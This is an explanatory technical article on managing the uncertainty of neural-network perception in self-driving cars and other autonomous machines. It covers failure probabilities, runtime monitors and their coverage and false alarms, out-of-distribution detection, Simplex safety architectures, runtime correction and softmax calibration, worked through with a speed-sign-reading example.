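# Handling the uncertainty of learned models in safety-critical autonomous systems

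## Why a learned component's errors need special treatment

Handling the uncertainty of learned models is a branch of safety engineering for machines that act with little or no human control, such as self-driving cars, aircraft with automated functions and mobile robots. These machines increasingly depend on data-driven models, which are programs, most often deep neural networks, whose behaviour comes mainly from training data instead of a written specification. A data-driven model will sometimes give a wrong output, and its developers cannot list beforehand the inputs that will cause one. Broadly, engineers can either try to catch wrong outputs while the machine is running and recover from them, or estimate how likely each output is to be wrong and adapt the machine's behaviour to the estimate.

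### What the model does in the machine

Roboticists commonly divide the work of an autonomous machine into sensing, planning and acting. In a car that reads speed-limit signs, sensing includes taking an image with the front camera and using a neural network to assign it to a class, such as "limit 50". Planning combines that class with the map and the surrounding traffic to choose a target speed, and acting controls the throttle and brakes. The planner relies on the sensing step's output, so a wrong class can lead to a wrong speed on the road. *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khan, Beena and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 186 studies, describes more generally how an uncertain estimate of the current state affects predictions, then decisions, then physical movement.

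Engineers define the behaviour of conventional software in code or explicit models. With a learned component, as Kläs (2018) explains in *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning*, an algorithm generalises the behaviour from a sample of data. Developers can therefore specify the intended behaviour only partly, and they cannot assure that the component will behave as expected in every case. For example, they can require it to recognise every valid speed-limit sign, but they use a network because nobody can write down which of all possible camera images count as a 30 sign. Inspecting the trained network does not help much either, because its internal structure rarely follows human intuition.

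### Software faults and errors on unspecified inputs

Safety engineers distinguish random hardware errors from systematic errors. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) quotes the definitions of both from ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles. Random hardware errors occur unpredictably during the life of a part and follow a probability distribution. Systematic errors follow deterministically from a cause that can be removed only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the documentation or the like. The standard covers both kinds of error in hardware but only systematic errors in software.

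Conventional software faults are not usually given a failure rate because they are reproducible. Suppose the car's code converts miles per hour to kilometres per hour with a wrong factor. A tester who sees one wrong value can reproduce it, find the line and correct it, which removes the fault for every road sign, so there is little reason to measure how often it occurs. Aravantinos and Schlicht (2020), in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain*, say that there is no acceptable reason for leaving a reproducible failure unfixed, and that this makes a meaningful failure rate for software very hard to obtain. Standards mostly prescribe a process instead. ISO 26262 grades safety requirements from A to D by the rigour they demand, and recommends that tests exercise the code more thoroughly at higher grades. The aviation software standard DO-178C, in a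 passage quoted in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020), similarly warns against quantifying the likelihood of software errors as one does for random hardware failures.

Now suppose that the network outputs "80" for a 30 sign with low sun behind it and wet snow across part of its face. The tester can reproduce this error as well, since the same image gives the same output, but there is no line of code to correct. The developers can add the image to the training data and retrain the network, which will probably fix the error for that image and perhaps for some similar ones. Retraining doesn't assure them that the network will read signs correctly in other unusual combinations of light and weather, and it may change outputs that used to be right.

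### The comparison with random hardware failures

Aravantinos and Schlicht, who worked at an automated-driving company and at Volkswagen's research group, argue that a deep network's failures can be treated as random, although the textbook view is that software can fail only systematically. A network may produce different results for two images that are identical except for a slight shift in a pedestrian's position. The images do differ, but Aravantinos and Schlicht argue that the same is true of the conditions in which hardware works and fails. A chip that worked yesterday and fails today in seemingly the same situation is not in exactly the same situation, because not every atom is in the same state. Engineers treat the failure as random because they can neither know nor control those differences. They are equally unable to predict how a deep network will respond to a small shift in an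 image, whereas they can work out a rule-based algorithm's response from its logic.

On this argument, "random" describes what the engineer can know, not the mechanism inside the component. If that is right, safety engineers can also treat networks with the methods they use against random hardware failures, by looking for faults during operation, reacting to them, and measuring what share of them the detection catches.

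Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, reaches a failure probability for a deterministic network without any appeal to atoms. A network that no longer learns in use is right or wrong about each particular input, always in the same way. What varies is which input turns up. Let w(x) be 1 if the network's output for input x is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let P(x) be the probability of meeting x in operation. Then, summing over all inputs,

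P(failure) = Σ w(x) · P(x)

Suppose the sign reader fails on every sign with low sun behind it and on nothing else. If one sign in 1,000 has low sun behind it, the failure probability is 0.1%. On a route where one sign in 50 has low sun behind it, the probability is 2%, even though the network is the same. Pai's own example is a detector of "No Entry" signs at airports, part of a system that alerts pilots when a taxiing aircraft nears a restricted area. He derives the network's required performance from a numerical safety target, which aircraft developers had previously done only for hardware.

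The formula also shows a limit to the comparison with hardware: engineers who apply hardware measurements to a network cannot also apply the usual remedy of fitting a spare. Two identical sensors often have random failures at different times, so a second one helps if their failures are independent, but two copies of one network fail together when given the same image.

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), Heidy Khlaaf rejects the borrowing of hardware methods more broadly. She argues that machine learning failures are systematic, like software failures, and that techniques that assume random failures do not uncover the design problems behind them. She adds that analyzing parts separately misses failures that emerge only from the whole system. She has a point about diagnosis, since a failure rate of 0.1% would not show the manufacturer that low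 sun caused the failures, or that the training set had hardly any pictures of it. But the rate can still matter for deciding whether the car is safe enough to drive. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) explains that systematic faults add to a system's overall failure rate whether or not anyone counts them, and that some very probably remain in a data-driven component after development. Khlaaf's objection therefore applies to using hardware methods as a substitute for examining the design, not to measuring and watching for the errors that remain.

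Standards bodies have since given these errors their own category. ISO's 2024 specification *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800) covers "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors" of AI elements as separate items. ISO already lists the document as due for revision.

### Fault, error, failure and the rest

The meanings of terms in this field vary between standards. In the software vocabulary that Khlaaf follows, an error comes first and a fault is its manifestation in the program. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) puts the fault first, which is the order used here. The table applies this order to the misread 30 sign and uses Khlaaf's definitions of hazard and risk.

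| Term | Meaning | In the car with the sign reader |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | The cause of an error; it can lie dormant | A weakness of the network on 30 signs against low sun |
| Error | A part of the system's state that may lead to a failure | The value "80" in the car's memory |
| Failure | The event of the delivered service departing from correct service | The car speeds up to 80 in a 30 zone |
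| Failure mode | The particular way in which something is wrong | "Limit read too high" |
| Hazard | A condition that can result in harm | A car far above the limit near people on foot |
| Risk | The probability of the hazard becoming reality, taken together with its severity | How often this happens and how badly it ends |

Many errors never become failures. If the sign reader outputs "80" but the map lists the road at 30 and the planner takes the lower value, the error does no damage. When an error becomes a failure also depends on where we draw the system's boundary. If we treat the sign reader as a system in its own right, it has failed as soon as it outputs "80".

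Failure modes need more care than machine-learning practice usually gives them. Aravantinos and Schlicht observe that a general count of missed objects is too coarse for safety work, because missing a pedestrian differs from missing a bicycle, and an angle error of 5° may be tolerable when one of 10° is not. For the sign reader, reading a limit too high risks a collision with a pedestrian, while reading it too low mostly holds up traffic. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022) therefore ties uncertainty to one failure mode at a time, such as reading the limit too high. Under its definition, an uncertainty of 100% means that nothing is known about whether the failure mode is present, whereas a failure probability of 100% would mean that it certainly is.

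The older vocabulary is difficult to apply to learned components. Gansch and Adee (2020), in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, note that established practice treats a malfunction as a departure from a well-defined specification, and that nobody can write a complete specification for a complex autonomous system. Avižienis and colleagues allow for this, since in their account a service can also fail because the specification described the function inadequately. Gansch and Adee think this is not enough and propose treating lack of knowledge as a root cause in its own right.

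### Where the uncertainty comes from

The oldest division of that lack of knowledge is between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is variability in the world and in measurements of it, such as sensor noise or spray on the lens. Statistics can describe it, but further study does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in the model's training or its developers' knowledge, such as a training set with hardly any signs at dusk, and more data can reduce it. The two can overlap. Khan and colleagues point out that uncertainty about weather is aleatoric to the extent that weather varies, and epistemic to the extent that developers modelled it badly or tested for it too little.

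Gansch and Adee add ontological uncertainty, which is not knowing that something relevant exists. They imagine an observer who keeps recording the positions of two planets in a universe. The observer can work out how likely a planet is to be in a given region, but in that model its position at any instant remains a matter of chance. The recorded frequencies differ somewhat from the true ones, and every new observation narrows the gap. Then the planets deviate from every prediction because there is a third planet, and the observer needs a new model. The equivalent for the sign reader is a type of sign that nobody on the development team knew about.

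This scheme helps in deciding whether to collect more data. It is less help in a moving car, which has no sensor for epistemic uncertainty. Kläs, of the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering in Germany, describes a more practical division, which he had proposed with Anna Maria Vollmer, and which sorts uncertainty by what engineers can do to measure it:

- *Model fit* is the error inherent in the learned model. Testers estimate it from the error rate on data that played no part in training.
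- *Input quality* covers the additional error from conditions such as poor light or low resolution. Testers estimate it by observing how the error rate changes with those conditions.
- *Scope compliance* concerns whether the model is operating in the setting for which its developers built and tested it. Test data from inside that setting say nothing about errors outside it, so the system has to monitor where it is and what it is facing.

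Kläs gives the example of a model that is tested on German traffic signs and then used outside its intended scope, on American roads. This can also happen within one country, because the signs change. He reports that Germany introduced, changed or withdrew more than 40 traffic signs in 2017 alone.

The two schemes' categories overlap. Model fit, for instance, includes some irreducible error, which no choice of model would remove, and error that depends on the training data and the modelling approach. The practical scheme is conceptually less neat, but it uses quantities that a car can observe on the road, such as rainfall and position.

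### One doubtful reading, two responses

Kläs and Jöckel, in *Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components*, illustrate the uncertainty wrapper, a component placed around a network, with three readings of a sign. Each time, the network outputs "speed limit 50" with 99.99% confidence, and the wrapper uses the car's GPS position and rain sensor to add an upper bound on the probability that the output is wrong.

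| Position | Rain | Network's own confidence | Upper bound on being wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mannheim, Germany | none | 99.99% | 0.2% |
| Mannheim, Germany | 7 mm per hour | 99.99% | 1.7% |
| New York | none | 99.99% | 100% |

These figures are illustrative. Taken literally, the network's confidence implies one wrong reading in 10,000 in all three cases. The bound for dry Mannheim allows for 20 times as many, and the bound for rain allows for 170 times as many. New York is outside the intended scope, so the bound gives no guarantee there.

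One response to the "50" read in the rain is an alarm. A runtime monitor, a component that checks the network's outputs and rejects those it classifies as unsafe, discards the reading, and the car proceeds as if there had been no sign, perhaps keeping to the last limit it confirmed. This is simple and spares the planner from handling probabilities, but it throws away a reading that, if the bound holds, is right at least 98.3% of the time. The other response is to pass on the "50" with the 1.7% bound on its probability of error. The planner might then adopt 50 on an empty road between fields, but drive at 30 outside a school until the map or another sign confirms the limit. Groß and colleagues regard the alarm as the special case in which uncertainty takes only the values 0 and 1, while Aravantinos and Schlicht doubt that safety engineering needs the values in between.

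Even if the 1.7% figure is completely reliable, the car's designers must decide whether it is low enough, and whether the answer is the same at 30 km/h as at 130 km/h. If it is too high, the car needs a safer action, and braking hard on a motorway may not be one. The designers also need a rule for reaching one judgement from several uncertain sources, because the camera captures many frames of the sign through the same rain and the map has its own errors. The 1.7% came from tests on particular signs with a particular camera. If either changes, the wrapper could keep reporting 1.7% long after the figure is no longer correct.

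## Detecting errors during operation and recovering from them

Discarding a doubtful speed-limit reading is a simple case of fault tolerance. Engineers who build fault-tolerant systems accept that some faults will remain, so they add mechanisms to detect the resulting errors and keep them from causing harm. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, divide this work into five steps: identifying threats, deciding what to check, detecting violations, recovering, and evaluating the result. They found that researchers had focused mostly on detection. Most studies of neural network monitors stop at flagging an output as unsafe and don't specify what the machine should do next.

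### Listing the faults and choosing a check

A fault model lists the kinds of fault that the mechanism must handle, such as a memory chip cell stuck at zero. Engineers can't make an equivalent list for the inside of a neural network, so Ferreira and colleagues classify the inputs that lead to wrong outputs. The table applies their classes to the sign reader.

| Class of input | Example for the sign reader |
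|---|---|
| In-distribution error: an ordinary input that the network still gets wrong | A clean 30 sign at noon, read as 80 |
| Novelty: something outside the network's classes | A new type of sign |
| Covariate shift: the same content in a changed image | Fog, snow or defective camera pixels |
| Semantic shift: a known object with an unusual appearance or position | A 30 sign hanging upside down from one bolt |
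| Adversarial input: a deliberate manipulation | A sticker that someone designed to make the network output "80" |

The class limits what recovery can achieve. A backup camera helps if the first one has defective pixels, and software can remove some of the noise that fog adds to an image. Neither helps with a new type of sign, because the network has no correct label to output, however good the image is.

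The next step is to turn a safety goal into something that a program can check. This can be easy for a mobile robot in a factory. To check that the robot won't hit a person, the program compares the robot's braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle, which a laser measures. An emergency braking system in a car is harder to check. It should stop for a pedestrian but may only need to slow slightly for a moving vehicle, and a simple laser signal doesn't distinguish the two. If the car stopped for every object, it would have poor availability, the share of time in which it delivers its service. Raw camera pixels are no better, because no simple rule connects them to a collision. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that engineers have to monitor the network that detects pedestrians, through its inputs, internal values or outputs.

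### How the main detectors work

Plausibility and consistency checks compare an output with what is physically or logically possible. A speed limit sign does not change from 50 to 80 and back within three camera frames, so a network that outputs that sequence has made at least one error. Researchers have built similar monitors for object detectors. These monitors flag objects that flicker in and out of a video, or boxes of an unusual size for their place in the image. Such checks are easy to understand, but they only catch errors that make the output implausible or inconsistent. If low sun makes the network output "80" for a 50 sign in every frame, the outputs are consistent and the check misses the error.

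Another approach is to compare redundant channels and treat disagreement as a warning. The channels can be an ensemble, meaning several networks that process the same image. The members should be accurate, independent and numerous enough, and independence is probably the hardest to achieve. Identical copies fail together, so it helps to use different architectures or training data. But every member has to process every image, which takes time or computing power that a car may not have.

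Different sensors are less likely to fail together. Ferreira and colleagues describe two monitors. One compares a camera network's division of the scene into regions with distances from LiDAR, a laser scanner. The other looks for objects that a detector finds in only one of two similar camera images. These comparisons are better at checking geometry than meaning. LiDAR can confirm that a flat plate stands beside the road, but not that the speed limit is 50. The map is more useful for checking the sign reader's output.

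The largest group of detectors tests whether an input is unlike the training data. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection, and they apply it at several points in the network:

- At the input, an autoencoder compresses each image and reconstructs it. Since engineers train it on normal images, it reconstructs unusual ones badly, and a large reconstruction error triggers the alarm.
- In the hidden layers, a monitor compares the network's internal values with those it recorded for the training images, for instance by distance from the nearest cluster.
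- At the output, a monitor rejects predictions with low scores, usually after some correction, because networks can be very confident and wrong.

Input tests don't need access to the network, so they can't take its particular weaknesses into account. Tests on hidden layers can, but the best layer to test differs between datasets. Ferreira and colleagues don't rank the methods, because researchers evaluated them in different ways and got conflicting results. In an earlier benchmark by some of the same authors, several methods that had looked good in their original papers gave unsatisfactory results.

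### Diagnostic coverage and false alarms

Engineers measure a detector by its diagnostic coverage, the share of relevant faults that it catches. Machine-learning researchers call the same ratio recall when they apply it to wrong outputs:

coverage = wrong outputs that the monitor rejects / all wrong outputs

A monitor that rejects everything has a coverage of 100%, so engineers also need the false alarm rate, which is the share of correct outputs that the monitor rejects. Suppose the sign reader makes 10,000 readings and 100 of them are wrong. A monitor with 90% coverage and a 5% false alarm rate catches 90 errors and rejects 495 correct readings. About 85% of its alarms are false, and with the same coverage and false alarm rate, this share rises as errors become rarer.

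The coverage of a network's monitor also depends on the test set. Nobody can list all the images that a network gets wrong, so engineers measure coverage on the wrong outputs that occur in testing.

Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, show how severe the trade-off can be on real driving images. They trained several monitors to predict when an object detector would miss something, using conditions such as weather, brightness and contrast, and also included a monitor that raised alarms at random. The table gives their results for hazardous misses, defined as failures to detect a stopped car in the region ahead.

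| Monitor | Hazardous misses caught, per 1,000 images | Hazardous misses left, per 1,000 images | Images rejected needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.5 | 2.3 | 43% |
| Naive Bayes | 2.2 | 3.5 | 39% |
| Decision tree | 1.1 | 3.8 | 40% |
| Neural network | 4.8 | 0.9 | 77% |
| Fuzzy rules (their own) | 0 | 5.0 | 3% |

The neural network caught about 85% of the hazardous misses, but a car using it would discard its camera's output most of the time. Salvi and colleagues prefer their fuzzy monitor because it preserves availability, but it caught none of the hazardous misses, so this test gives no evidence that it makes the car safer. They attribute the result to having already excluded the conditions in which the detector was unreliable, which left little room for improvement.

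These figures are too uncertain to rank the monitors. All the monitors were tested on the same detector, so caught and uncaught hazardous misses should add up to the same total in each row, but the totals range from 3.8 to 5.7 per 1,000 images. With roughly 2,300 test images, that is only about nine to thirteen hazardous misses. Misses of all kinds were far more common, but on these the naive Bayes and decision-tree monitors still did no better than the random one.

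### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

The case for out-of-distribution detection rests on an assumption that networks are right on inputs like their training data and wrong on others. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that this is a poor substitute for what a monitor should do. They define the scope of a network f as the set of inputs on which it is right. If Ω(x) is the correct answer for input x, the scope is

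D(f) = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }

The ideal monitor accepts every input that the network handles correctly and rejects all others. Guérin and colleagues call this out-of-model-scope detection. The inputs to reject depend on the particular network, because two networks trained on the same data will usually make different errors.

Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs only partly overlap. A network can be right on unfamiliar inputs, and a monitor that rejects these reduces availability. In one example, a network classified 93.7% of a set of small photographs correctly. Doubling their brightness reduced this to 80.4%, and tripling and quadrupling it reduced accuracy to 55.2% and 37.9%. There is no obvious point at which the photographs become unfamiliar, and a monitor that rejected all of them at double brightness would discard about four correct outputs for every wrong one. A network can also be wrong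 on familiar inputs, which is more dangerous because a detector of unfamiliar inputs is supposed to accept them.

To find out how much this matters, Guérin and colleagues combined each of three public image collections, two of everyday objects and one of house numbers, with nine sets of unfamiliar images. Three of the nine sets contained classes that the network didn't know, three contained images with altered brightness, blur or pixelation, and three contained adversarial attacks. They used the resulting 27 datasets with two network architectures, which made 54 test cases.

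They first simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, using their knowledge of which set each image came from. In the 18 cases with unknown classes, the detector's median recall of the network's errors was below 0.93. The errors it missed were all on ordinary test images. Recall was even lower for altered images and attacks, because the network classifies some of those images correctly, so its errors on ordinary images make up a larger share of the total.

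The 7% probably makes the method look better than it is, because it depends on how many unfamiliar images the test contains. Suppose a network is wrong on 6% of familiar images and on every image of an unknown class. In a test with 1,000 images of each kind, a perfect detector of unknown classes catches 1,000 of 1,060 errors, or 94%. On a road where one image in 100 shows an unknown class, the network makes 10 errors on unknown classes and about 59 on familiar images in every 1,000 images. The same detector then catches about 14% of the errors.

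Guérin and colleagues next compared six real monitors in all 54 cases, two that used hidden layers and four that used output scores. The ranking depended on whether the monitors were judged on detecting actual errors or unfamiliar inputs. A monitor called Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the network's internal values for the training images, had the highest recall of actual errors but not of unfamiliar inputs. An engineer who chose a monitor by its published out-of-distribution score could therefore miss the one that detects errors best.

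They also found a simple way to improve Outside-the-Box. Developers normally include misclassified training images when they define what the monitor accepts as safe. One of the networks tested had 127 such images out of 50,000. Leaving such images out made the boxes tighter and raised mean recall from 0.75 to 0.77, which means the monitor still missed 23% of the errors on average. About two thirds of its rejections were still justified.

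The new target doesn't require new kinds of detector. Researchers can run existing detectors on labelled images and count the errors they catch. On the road there are no labels, so a monitor still has to rely on indirect signs of error. Its measured recall also still depends on which images the testers chose, so Ferreira and colleagues, who support the new target, keep the list of threats as a guide to what a test set should contain.

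### FAME: a monitor built from a written rule

A different way to build a monitor is to start from a safety requirement instead of the training data. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, do this with a system called FAME, short for Formal Assurance and Monitoring Environment. It targets silent failures, which are confident wrong outputs that come without a crash or an error code. Engineers write the requirement in signal temporal logic, a notation for how measured values must develop over time, and a generator turns it into a small program that runs alongside the network. One of their examples is

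G((dist < 30 ∧ is_ped) ⇒ F[0, 0.1](conf > 0.8))

G means "always" and F[0, 0.1] means "at some point within the next 0.1 seconds", so whenever a pedestrian is less than 30 metres away, the network's confidence must exceed 0.8 within 0.1 seconds.

In an experiment in CARLA, a driving simulator, Yang and Wang used a related rule, which required any object classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead to keep a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. The monitor used less than 0.1% of the processor time of the detection network. It gave no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs. In 100 difficult runs, with rain, fog, glare and partly hidden pedestrians, the network broke the rule 31 times and the monitor caught 29 of these failures (93.5%). In one run the car turned into low sun and the network lost a nearby pedestrian for 12 frames. The monitor raised the alarm because a person it had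 been tracking had disappeared without leaving the area.

In both missed cases, the network labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, with high confidence. The rule covered the confidence and consistency of pedestrian detections, not wrong labels. Yang and Wang call this a gap in the specification and propose a new rule that the network must never label a true pedestrian as a statue. A simulator can check that rule because it contains the true identity of every object. A car in traffic lacks this information, so it would need some other clue, perhaps that the object labelled a statue is walking. The original rule is similarly limited because it applies only to objects the network has classified as pedestrians, so it cannot catch cases where the network never detects a person.

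ISO 26262 calls for independent safety mechanisms with sufficient diagnostic coverage, and Yang and Wang offer FAME as one. Its 93.5% coverage is debatable support for this, because they counted a failure when the network's output broke the property from which they had generated the monitor. The figure therefore mainly measures how faithfully the monitor applies its rule, and is weaker evidence that the rule covers the errors that cause accidents. The samples are also small. Yang and Wang calculate, with 95% confidence, that the true false alarm rate in ordinary runs is at most 3.6%. At that rate, a car that met ten such situations a day could have a false alarm about every three days. The same statistical method gives a range of about 79% to 99% for the coverage.

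In simulation, testers can repeat a dangerous scene safely, vary the fog or the sun angle step by step, and count every missed pedestrian, but they can't learn how often such scenes occur on real roads. The 31 failures in 100 runs reflect how hard Yang and Wang made the runs. They acknowledge that their evidence covers one simulator, one network and one family of rules, and that FAME can't protect against a danger nobody wrote a rule for.

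### Recovery and the time it takes

Once a monitor raises an alarm, the system needs a safe response. The mildest is to replace the doubtful value. A car, for example, can take the speed limit from the map, use a backup sensor, or clean up the image and process it again. It can also fall back on a broader class, such as "vehicle" when the network's output doesn't clearly favor "car" or "truck". If no good replacement exists, the car can switch to a simpler channel that doesn't depend on the suspect network, stop, or ask a person to take over.

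These reactions take very different amounts of time. The braking figures in the table are calculated for a deceleration of 6 m/s², with no delay before the brakes act.

| Reaction | What it requires | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the value | Another source for the same quantity | One or a few frames, at 0.1 s each for a camera with 10 frames per second |
| Switch to a simpler channel | A channel that engineers have verified for the current situation | Until its next measurement, plus the manoeuvre it orders |
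| Stop | A place where stopping is safe | 2.3 s and 16 m from 50 km/h; 6 s and 109 m from 130 km/h |
| Hand over to a person | Someone who is alert and can understand the situation | However long the person needs; the car covers 36 m in each second at 130 km/h |

The time available to recover from an error can be very short. Salvi and colleagues analyse a case in which a car approaches a stopped vehicle and its object-tracking software drops the vehicle after nine consecutive missed detections. Five more misses lead to a crash. At 10 frames per second, a monitor that reacts only once the software has dropped the vehicle has half a second to change the outcome, far too little for a driver who needs five seconds to take over.

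Ferreira and colleagues report that complex vision-based systems usually default to handover or emergency braking, and that either can be dangerous. Handover is hazardous when the situation demands a fast reaction, and an emergency stop may be unsafe on a motorway. The choice of fallback also affects how many false alarms engineers can accept. A few false alarms a day hardly matter if each only makes the car use the speed limit from the map, but one that makes the car brake hard in fast traffic creates a hazard.

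### Simplex architectures

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha introduced for control systems, is a well-developed way of switching to a simpler channel. A complex controller with good performance runs the machine, and a monitor switches to a simple, verified controller when the machine approaches an unsafe region. The switch has to happen while the simple controller can still keep the machine safe. Formally, the machine must start in a set of states from which the simple controller always has a safe action that keeps the machine in the set. For a car, this roughly means never driving so fast that it can't stop for an obstacle that the backup detects.

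Sha and others later applied the idea to perception. In their Perception Simplex, a learned system drives, while a separate safety layer looks for obstacles with LiDAR and a conventional geometric algorithm. Engineers can prove that the algorithm detects an obstacle of height y at distance x whenever

y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. Suppose k is 0.01 and b is 0.2 metres. The algorithm is then certain to detect an obstacle 0.7 metres high from 50 metres away, and this distance limits how fast the car may drive. If the learned system misses the obstacle, the safety layer stops the car. Its weakness is caution. It detects that something is there but not what it is or whether it is in the car's lane, so it also brakes for harmless objects beside the road.

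*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) reduces this caution by letting the two layers exchange information. The safety layer can send its constraints to the learned planner, which can then try a new route before the safety layer forces a stop. The safety layer also receives the lane boundaries that the learned system detects, and uses them to brake for obstacles in the car's own lane, release the throttle for those in the next lane, and ignore the rest. Safety engineers normally forbid a verified layer to use unverified outputs, so Bansal and colleagues work out when using them preserves the original guarantee, which covers only missed obstacles.

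The main condition is that the borrowed output must be independent of the function that the safety layer protects. Lane detection qualifies if it neither feeds obstacle detection nor depends on it. An output from further upstream, such as a preprocessed image that the obstacle detector also uses, does not qualify, because one fault there could disable both the obstacle detector and its backup. Outputs from further downstream don't qualify either, because they would create a feedback loop that the proof doesn't cover. The guarantee also requires working sensors, a speed below the provable limit, and obstacles that are stationary or moving away, so it doesn't cover crossing pedestrians or oncoming cars.

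Bansal and colleagues assume correct lane detection in their tests but argue that the guarantee loses nothing if it fails, because a car that can't find its lane is in danger anyway. Their own formulas show a cost. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane error leads to an unsafe action, f₂ the same probability for a missed obstacle, and f₃ the probability that a lane error also misleads the safety layer. If lane detection and obstacle detection are both wrong, the probability of an unsafe action is

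- f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ without a safety layer,
- f₁ with Perception Simplex,
- f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ with Synergistic Simplex.

With made-up values of 10%, 80% and 50% for f₁, f₂ and f₃, these come to 82%, 10% and 46%. Bansal and colleagues call the added risk marginal, which is true only if the two errors rarely coincide or f₃ is small. In their simulated car, one end-to-end network produces both the lanes and the obstacle detections. Neither output feeds into the other, as their definition requires, but glare on the camera might well cause errors in both.

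The researchers tested each design in ten runs per situation. With an undetected obstacle in the car's own lane, the learned system alone collided every time, and both Simplex designs stopped every time. With the obstacle in a neighbouring lane, no design collided, but Perception Simplex completed only one route in ten because it braked to a halt in the others. Synergistic Simplex completed seven. The simulated network couldn't accept constraints from the safety layer, so the researchers tested that link separately with another planner, which found a way past the obstacle in 29 of 39 runs. The results illustrate the gain in availability, but ten runs with stationary obstacles provide little evidence about rare failures, so the safety claim depends on the proof and its assumptions.

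### Correcting the value at runtime

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, keep the normal controller and change the state estimate it receives. They test this on a cruise control system that uses camera-based networks to keep its lane and its distance from the car ahead. Before deployment, they collect about 5,000 pairs of true states and network estimates from three hours of simulated driving. They use these pairs to train a second network that takes an estimate and returns a set of true states that could have produced it. During operation, the correction picks the riskiest state in the set and passes it to the controller. If the camera network estimates a gap of 30 metres and the set runs from 22 to 33, the controller acts as if the gap were 22. The method raises no alarm, but the car drives more cautiously when the set is wider.

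Miao and colleagues prove that this keeps the car safe under two main conditions. The set must contain the true state, and any control action that is safe in a riskier state must also be safe in a less risky one. The second condition seems reasonable for the distance to the car ahead. It might not hold with another car close behind, but they count only leaving the lane and hitting the car in front as unsafe.

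Miao and colleagues ran 54 simulated scenarios, combining three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers. With perfect perception, all 54 were safe. With the camera networks, only the nine in clear weather were safe, and the correction made 33 of the other 45 safe too. The corrected runs took 2.8% longer on average than runs with perfect perception, so the added safety did not come from driving very slowly. In the 12 scenarios that still failed, the set did not contain the true state. It contained the true state 91.2% of the time on test data, and Miao and colleagues concede that any method that learns the set from data will sometimes miss the true state.

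The steering controller also seems to have mattered. On the same roads and in the same weather, the correction rescued all 15 unsafe scenarios with one controller, 12 with another and only 6 with the third. This may be because some controllers steered the car into positions that were rare in the training data, where the learned set was least reliable.

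## Estimating how likely an output is to be wrong

An uncertainty estimate gives the planner the probability that an output is wrong, whereas a monitor gives only a yes or no. If the sign reader outputs "50" with an estimated 2% chance of error, about 2 in every 100 readings with that estimate should be wrong. An estimator is calibrated if its estimates match the actual error rates in this way. The estimate can come from the network itself or from a separate component that observes the network's operating conditions.

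### Softmax scores

Most classification networks already output something that looks like a probability. The last layer produces a raw score a_c for each class c, and the softmax function turns the raw scores into positive values that add up to 1:

v_c = exp(a_c) / Σ_k exp(a_k)

Suppose the sign reader has only the classes "30", "50" and "80", and its raw scores for an image are 4, 2 and 0. The softmax values are then 87%, 12% and 2% after rounding. The simplest uncertainty estimate is one minus the largest value, here 13%. Another estimate uses the gap between the two largest values.

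In practice the largest value is often too high. Aravantinos and Schlicht trace this overconfidence to the training labels. The label for an image of a 30 sign puts 100% on "30" and 0% on everything else, even if the image is so blurred that a person would hesitate. Training pushes the network's values towards these labels. A common measure of training error is −ln v, where v is the softmax value of the correct class. If the raw scores above double to 8, 4 and 0, the value for "30" rises from 87% to 98% and the training error falls from 0.14 to 0.02, but the network still picks the same class. A large network that already classifies nearly all its training images correctly can keep lowering the error by scaling up its scores. On the road, it may then output equally high values for signs it misreads.

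Engineers can correct the softmax values after training, a step called recalibration. The simplest method, temperature scaling, divides all raw scores by a constant T before applying softmax. With T = 2, the scores 8, 4 and 0 become 4, 2 and 0, and the highest softmax value falls from 98% to 87%. Engineers choose T using labelled images that were not used in training. Dividing by T doesn't change which class has the highest value, so the network makes the same errors as before. T is also the same for every image. Suppose the network is wrong on 0.5% of signs in dry weather and 8% in rain, but has similar softmax values in both. Temperature scaling can get the average right and still leave the estimated chance of error too high in dry weather and far too low in rain.

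### Dropout, ensembles and other changes to the network

A second group of methods measures how much the output varies across different versions of the network. In dropout sampling, the software processes the same image many times, switching off a different random set of connections each time, and averages the softmax values. If "50" has by far the highest value in some passes and "80" in others, the average is spread over both. In a deep ensemble, developers train several networks from different random starting points and average their outputs.

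Other methods need only one pass. With learned confidence, the network has an extra output c between 0 and 1. During training, the software mixes the network's class probabilities p with the correct answer y:

p′ = c·p + (1 − c)·y

A low confidence value c mixes more of the correct answer into the network's prediction during training, but it also adds a penalty proportional to −log(c). A low c therefore reduces the total loss only on images that the network would probably get wrong. In evidential learning, the network outputs an amount of evidence for each class, and a low total means high uncertainty.

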